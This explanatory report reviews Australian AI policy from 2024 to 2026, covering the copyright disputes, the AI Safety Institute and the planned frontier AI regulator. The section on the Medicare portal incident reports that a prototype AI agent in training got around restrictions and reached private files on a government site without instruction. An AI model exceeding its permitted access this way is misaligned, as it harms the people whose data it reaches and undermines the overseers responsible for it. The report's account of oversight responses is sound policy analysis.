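A text and data mining exception would let developers copy protected works for training without permission or payment. The MEAA had urged the inquiry to strictly limit any such exceptions and require informed consent. In October 2025, musicians told another Senate committee that they should be paid, and one warned that an opt-out system would pit individual artists against global companies, according to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026).

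On 26 October 2025, the government ruled out a copyright exception for AI. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of creative industry groups, quoted Attorney-General Michelle Rowland as saying this gave creators certainty. It also noted that the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had recommended waiting three years before creating any such exception.

The decision was consistent with the position of the 2024 committee, which had said companies should license work under existing copyright law. But none of the committee's thirteen recommendations mentions the exception, and Rowland's quoted explanation does not refer to the report. The decision also left much of Recommendation 9 unimplemented. It preserves creators' right to object to the use of their work, but does not help them find out whether a company has used it.

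The government's April 2026 response to the committee repeated the decision. It named three priorities on which the Attorney-General's Department had consulted the reference group:

- how different licensing arrangements could support AI development in Australia
- how copyright law applies to material made with AI
- how to make enforcement cheaper, possibly through a small claims forum

Licensing is relevant to payment, and a small claims forum might help an individual photographer with a modest claim. The priorities do not include compulsory disclosure of training data or payment for outputs. The government created the reference group before the committee existed, so continuing to use it was consistent with Recommendation 8 but does not show that the recommendation had any effect.

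The government's response replied directly to the 2024 report, and creative groups treated it that way. Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026) reprinted the copyright passage alongside the committee's references to the agency's submission.

### The 2026 dispute over permission

The copyright question reopened within months because AI companies wanted to train models in Australia. In July 2026, they were proposing a fund for creators, according to *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026). *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (Australasian Lawyer, 2026) described Anthropic's terms. *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech’s copyright violations* (AdNews, 2026) reported that more than 7,000 people had signed an open letter from creators.

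Albanese appeared to side with the creators in his July speech. He said no company should use Australian work to train AI unless the artist controlled its use and price, and added, "Anything less, is theft." The wording resembles the 2024 committee's, but he did not cite its report, and creators had been making the same accusation for years. Rita Matulionyte, a legal scholar at Macquarie University, observed in *Australia wants to ‘manage’ AI* (2026) that he gave no details of the law he promised.

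In September, Senator David Pocock, who had sat on the 2024 committee, tabled confidential government proposals that seemed to contradict the speech. Information Age described two options. A developer could sign enough deals with rights companies and then train on any unprotected Australian material, or it could sign deals with collecting societies, which would also license the work of non-members in the same industry. Under both options, creators who wanted to opt out would have to protect their work digitally.

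Suppose a songwriter belongs to no collecting society and has posted her recordings online without digital protection. Under the first option, a developer that had enough deals with other people could use her songs without asking her. Under the second, a society she never joined could license them. Collective licensing might get her some money and save developers from negotiating with thousands of individuals, but it would not give her the control over use and price that Albanese had promised.

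Michaelia Cash, the Coalition's legal affairs spokesperson, called the plan a text and data mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on". Rightsholders made the same objection in a letter of 19 October published by the News Media Alliance (2026). They and the Digital Creators Coalition, which also quoted Albanese's speech, called on the government to keep to its October 2025 decision.

Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) reported that by November the options under discussion included a central fund. Developers argued that individual agreements would be impractical. Rod Sims, the former competition regulator who had led Australia's scheme to make Google and Meta pay for news, answered that supermarkets routinely deal with far more suppliers. He wanted commercial negotiation, with courts settling disputes. APRA AMCOS had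 told the 2026 joint committee that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years, which weakens any claim that developers had tried negotiation and found it unworkable.

In Recommendation 31, the joint committee proposed making it "easier and fairer" for creators to be paid by companies that train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that did not comply. Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators’ work*, reports that related recommendations covered disclosure of training data and AI-generated likenesses. The committee did not explain how payment would work, and the government expected to publish draft legislation in early 2027.

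These proposals resemble Recommendation 9 of 2024, which also combined disclosure with payment. However, the new payment recommendation concerns training in Australia, so it may not help creators whose work companies have already used overseas. Bansal presents it as part of the 2026 dispute and does not trace it to the earlier report. APRA AMCOS had lobbied the new committee directly, and the leaked options had already put payment on the committee's agenda, so its members had ample reason to address payment even without the 2024 recommendations.

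The music industry still opposed a new compensation scheme, according to Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026). APRA AMCOS's *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* nevertheless welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work. Four days before the committee reported, Shine Lawyers began investigating a possible class action against developers including OpenAI, Meta and Google. Bansal points out that a payment scheme assumes developers can train their models if they pay, while the class action would argue that they needed consent.

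## From the National AI Plan to a planned AI safety regulator, 2025–2026

Recommendations 1 to 3 depended on Parliament passing a new AI law, and during 2025 the government moved away from proposing one. In August, the Productivity Commission advised the government to pause work on the mandatory guardrails until it had checked existing laws for gaps. The Commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, recommended that governments use existing laws and regulators to limit harm, and introduce rules specific to a technology "only as a last resort".

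The Commission's reasons were economic. It thought AI would probably raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over the next decade, though it called the figure very uncertain, and it feared that poorly designed regulation would slow adoption. The figure is an estimate of what AI might add to the whole economy, not of how much a guardrails Act would reduce that gain, which would depend on how Parliament wrote the Act.

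The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. The plan has three goals: to capture the opportunity of AI, spread its benefits and keep Australians safe. For the third, the government relied on existing laws, as the Commission noted with approval, and did not commit to legislating the guardrails. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, nevertheless acknowledged that AI was likely to worsen national security risks and create "new and unknown threats". The government thus still accepted the department's 2024 reason for proposing guardrails on general-purpose models, which was unforeseeable risk, but it no longer proposed them.

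McGrath and Reynolds, the Coalition senators who dissented in 2024, had also wanted an AI Act only as a last resort. By the end of 2025, the Labor government's position on an Act was closer to their dissent than to the majority report of the committee, which a Labor senator had chaired.

### The AI Safety Institute

A week before the plan, the government announced an Australian AI Safety Institute. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Tim Ayres, the industry minister, and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said it would evaluate emerging AI capabilities, share information and support timely action on risks. The institute received $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, with $7.9 million a year after that.

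Safety advocates welcomed the announcement of an AI Safety Institute. In Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors called an institute "one of the key measures experts have been calling for". The coalition described the announcement as a "great start" but warned that the institute's success would depend on its leadership and a focused mission.

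The institute is closer to what Senator Pocock requested in 2024 than to anything the committee recommended. According to Australians for AI Safety, such calls began in 2023, before the committee existed.

### The government response of April 2026

The government tabled its formal response 16 months after the committee reported. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which had written the proposals paper, coordinated the response and consulted 21 other agencies.

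The Australian Government sorted the committee's thirteen recommendations into seven themes, from data centres to elections. Each part of its response lists the numbers of the recommendations it addresses and then describes current policy. Eight of the thirteen appear under two themes. Governments often answer recommendations one at a time and say whether they agree with each, but here the government did not say whether it accepted any of the committee's recommendations. It did say it had "accepted" two recommendations on automated decisions, but those came from the Robodebt royal commission.

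This format makes it hard to tell what the government rejected. Part 3, on safety and regulation, lists Recommendation 3 among those it addresses but does not discuss whether general-purpose models should count as high-risk. The response never uses the terms "high-risk" or "mandatory guardrails", and it uses "general-purpose" only when comparing AI with technologies such as electricity and the internet.

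In Part 3, the government agreed that a "comprehensive regulatory approach is essential" but preferred to keep established laws as the foundation rather than introduce an AI Act. These included laws on privacy, consumer protection, online safety and discrimination. Part 3 also listed changes to particular laws. Some were still to come, such as a digital duty of care that would make technology companies responsible for preventing harm on their services. Others predated the committee's report, such as the August 2024 amendment to the Criminal Code to cover sexual images made with AI.

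This effectively rejected Recommendation 1. It also fell short of Option 1, because the government promised to keep existing laws up to date but did not commit to putting the guardrails in them. It did not address the committee's concern that piecemeal reform would leave some rights unprotected. Recommendation 2, on how to define a high-risk category, could not apply because the law had no such category.

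The AI Safety Institute was the closest the government's response came to addressing Recommendation 3. The institute's work would include monitoring and testing frontier models and reporting its findings to ministers and regulators. But the government wrote that it "will not be a regulator", and the response describes no power to make a developer hand over a model or answer questions. If the institute has to rely on developers' cooperation, it could get answers as incomplete as those the committee received in 2024.

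### Mandatory standards return

Just over three months after the government tabled its response, *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), published on independent MP Kate Chaney's website on 10 July, reported that Charlton had indicated the government was considering new regulatory powers and stronger enforcement. He distinguished everyday harms from frontier risks that could create entirely new kinds of harm.

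On 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised mandatory Australian Standards for AI. He created an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate their design and aimed to bring legislation to Parliament early in 2027. He described the government's previous response to AI as "issue-by-issue, sector by sector". The 2024 committee had made a similar point about the law, but Albanese was describing how ministers had divided the work, a division he considered natural.

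Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called the speech a "significant policy pivot". The decision to legislate was a pivot, but most of the detail concerned data centres. Their owners would have to underwrite new power supply, put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out, and pay for any extra water infrastructure. Albanese did not propose independent testing of frontier models, and he warned that trying to legislate for every possible risk could cost Australia investment.

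Ministers published a list of AI safety priorities the following week. Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at the Queensland University of Technology, welcomed the "renewed energy" in Australian AI policy. According to Fraser (2026), the priorities included the digital duty of care, privacy reform, safety at work, and consumer risks such as surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to set what each customer pays. These priorities deal with how people and companies use AI. The Australian Government said the list was not exhaustive and that the AI Safety Institute had begun testing frontier systems.

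### The Medicare portal incident

In a speech about the institute, Charlton said AI systems were already cheating and deceiving, and that the time to act was while this behaviour was "still confined to the testing lab". An incident in June 2026 showed that such behaviour could reach the outside world before a model's release.

White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that on 18 June an OpenAI agent breached the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a web portal connected with Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching health and medical statistics. No person had told the agent to break in, and White describes the breach as the first publicly known incident of its kind on a government website. The agent was a prototype still in training, and it got around restrictions to reach a section that held private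 files, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

OpenAI told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks later, in a message to a general email inbox that staff checked once a day. Albanese made the incident public about two weeks after that, while at the United Nations in New York. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the effect on government systems was minor but called the access and the delay "completely unacceptable". Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that emails and texts showed delays in Canberra as well.

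The incident supports the safety advocates' argument for regulating models before release. Nobody had deployed the agent for a high-risk use, so a law based on uses would barely have applied. Recommendation 3 would have worked better because it would have placed duties on OpenAI as the developer. But the ten guardrails did not include a separate duty to report incidents to the government, and a test just before release comes too late if a model causes harm during training.

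### The 2026 joint committee's early advice

Both houses of Parliament set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, before OpenAI reported the breach, but the breach shaped the committee's first advice.

The committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), it recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give Australian security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the letter, which raises some doubt about how independent the advice was.

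OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the committee and said the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. He also described new monitoring that let staff stop training if a model used the internet in a way it was not supposed to. The exchange was friendlier than those the 2024 committee had with Amazon, Google and Meta, but supporting mandatory incident reporting is a much smaller commitment than disclosing training data.

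### The November 2026 plan

On 10 November, Albanese announced that the government would legislate safety and security duties for frontier AI companies and create a regulator to enforce them. The duties would form part of the Australian AI Standards legislation, according to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*, alongside the rules for data centres and copyright. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists six of them. Companies would have to:

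- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and reduce major risks from their models
- notify the government of cybersecurity incidents
- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- adapt as standards and rules change with the technology

White reported in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the regulator would work with the AI Safety Institute, which has the technical expertise, and could impose "significant" penalties. This would give the institute's findings some force, because the regulator could act on them. The regulator cannot start work until Parliament passes the legislation, although some news reports described it as already established. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported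 that the government had not set a date for introducing the legislation, although in July Albanese had aimed for early 2027.

The government also released a rapid review of the Medicare incident, which it had commissioned in September. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the review made 18 recommendations and that Albanese said the government had accepted all of them. The Senate committee had waited 16 months for a response that accepted none of its recommendations individually. But some of the review's recommendations were easy to accept because they asked the government only to consider a measure, such as criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the rules.

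White presents the November plan as the government's response to the Medicare incident. The incident explains much of the plan's content, especially the duty to report quickly and the requirement for security controls during development. But Charlton had spoken of new powers two months before OpenAI told the government about the breach, so the incident does not explain why ministers first considered them.

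OpenAI said it would work with the government on the legislation. Anna-Maria Arabia, whom the government had named to lead a new Australian Council on AI Strategy, supported the standards but thought the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain. She wanted companies to train models in Australia and saw copyright licensing as the first barrier. Australian law does have limited reach, since a regulator in Canberra would find it hard to inspect a training run in another country. But the duties would apply to frontier companies that operate in Australia, so the government could also use access to Australian customers as leverage.

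### How the plan differs from Recommendation 3

The November plan and Recommendation 3 both put binding duties on the developers of AI models, whatever the models are used for, but they differ in most other respects.

| | Recommendation 3 (2024) | November 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models, possibly including firms that adapt them | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
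| What triggers the duties | The model is general-purpose, whatever its size or ability | The company develops one of the most technologically advanced models |
| What the duties require | The ten proposed guardrails, including testing, disclosure of data sources, human oversight and a way to challenge results | Security controls, risk reduction, incident reporting, independent assessment, published safety frameworks and adaptation to new rules |
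| Who enforces them | An independent regulator, under the Option 3 model that the committee endorsed | A new AI safety regulator working with the AI Safety Institute |

The narrower coverage solves the problem of the Hobart retailer, which would owe none of the six duties because it is not a frontier AI company. On this point the plan is closer to what Good Ancestors asked for in 2024 than to what the committee recommended.

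Defining the category by reference to the most advanced models could also leave out dangerous models that trail them. An open-weight model released a year behind the leaders might have the same dangerous abilities that brought the leading models under the law a year earlier, and anyone could download it. Yet its developer might escape the duties because other models had since advanced. A fixed capability threshold would avoid this. The government has announced a general definition but has not yet published the legislation, so it could still add such a threshold.

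The six duties also do not address most of the committee's complaints about the companies. None requires a developer to let people challenge an automated result or to disclose its training data, though the same legislation is meant to deal with copyright. The duties also do not cover an employer who uses AI to reject job applicants, which would have been a natural example for the list in Recommendation 2. The plan revives binding rules for some developers, but not the committee's proposed law for high-risk uses across the economy.

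### The joint committee's final report

The 2026 joint committee published its final report, with more than 40 recommendations, two weeks after Albanese's announcement. Dynamic Business reported that the committee discussed the proposed AI safety regulator and noted that the prime minister had already announced it. The report therefore cannot have caused the plan, but the October letter calling for independent checks came early enough to have influenced it.

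The committee also supported conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia and wanted some computing capacity reserved for domestic use, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. The committee called for a dedicated parliamentary committee to monitor AI. Technology executives quoted in Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* thought the recommendations were a solid start if the government acted on them.

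Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations*, from an inquiry by the public accounts committee, includes a recommendation for a statutory joint committee to provide continuous oversight of AI and emerging technologies. The idea of a specialist committee did not come from the Senate committee's 2024 recommendations, and this proposal is a closer precedent for the 2026 joint committee than anything the Senate committee proposed. However, Parliament chose a temporary select committee instead of a permanent one.

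### Official references to the 2024 report

The government response to the Senate committee's report is the most extensive official document to refer to it. It links each recommendation to existing or planned policies, but does not credit the committee with prompting any of them.

Another Australian parliamentary report on AI refers to the 2024 inquiry more briefly. Its opening chapter lists the inquiry with three others under the heading of existing parliamentary work and gives the month of the inquiry's final report. The citation is only background, and the report does not rely on any of the inquiry's findings.

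Ministers did not mention the report in the July speech announcing the return to mandatory standards or in the accompanying media release. In the release, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton presented the standards as building on the government's own expectations for data centres, published that March.
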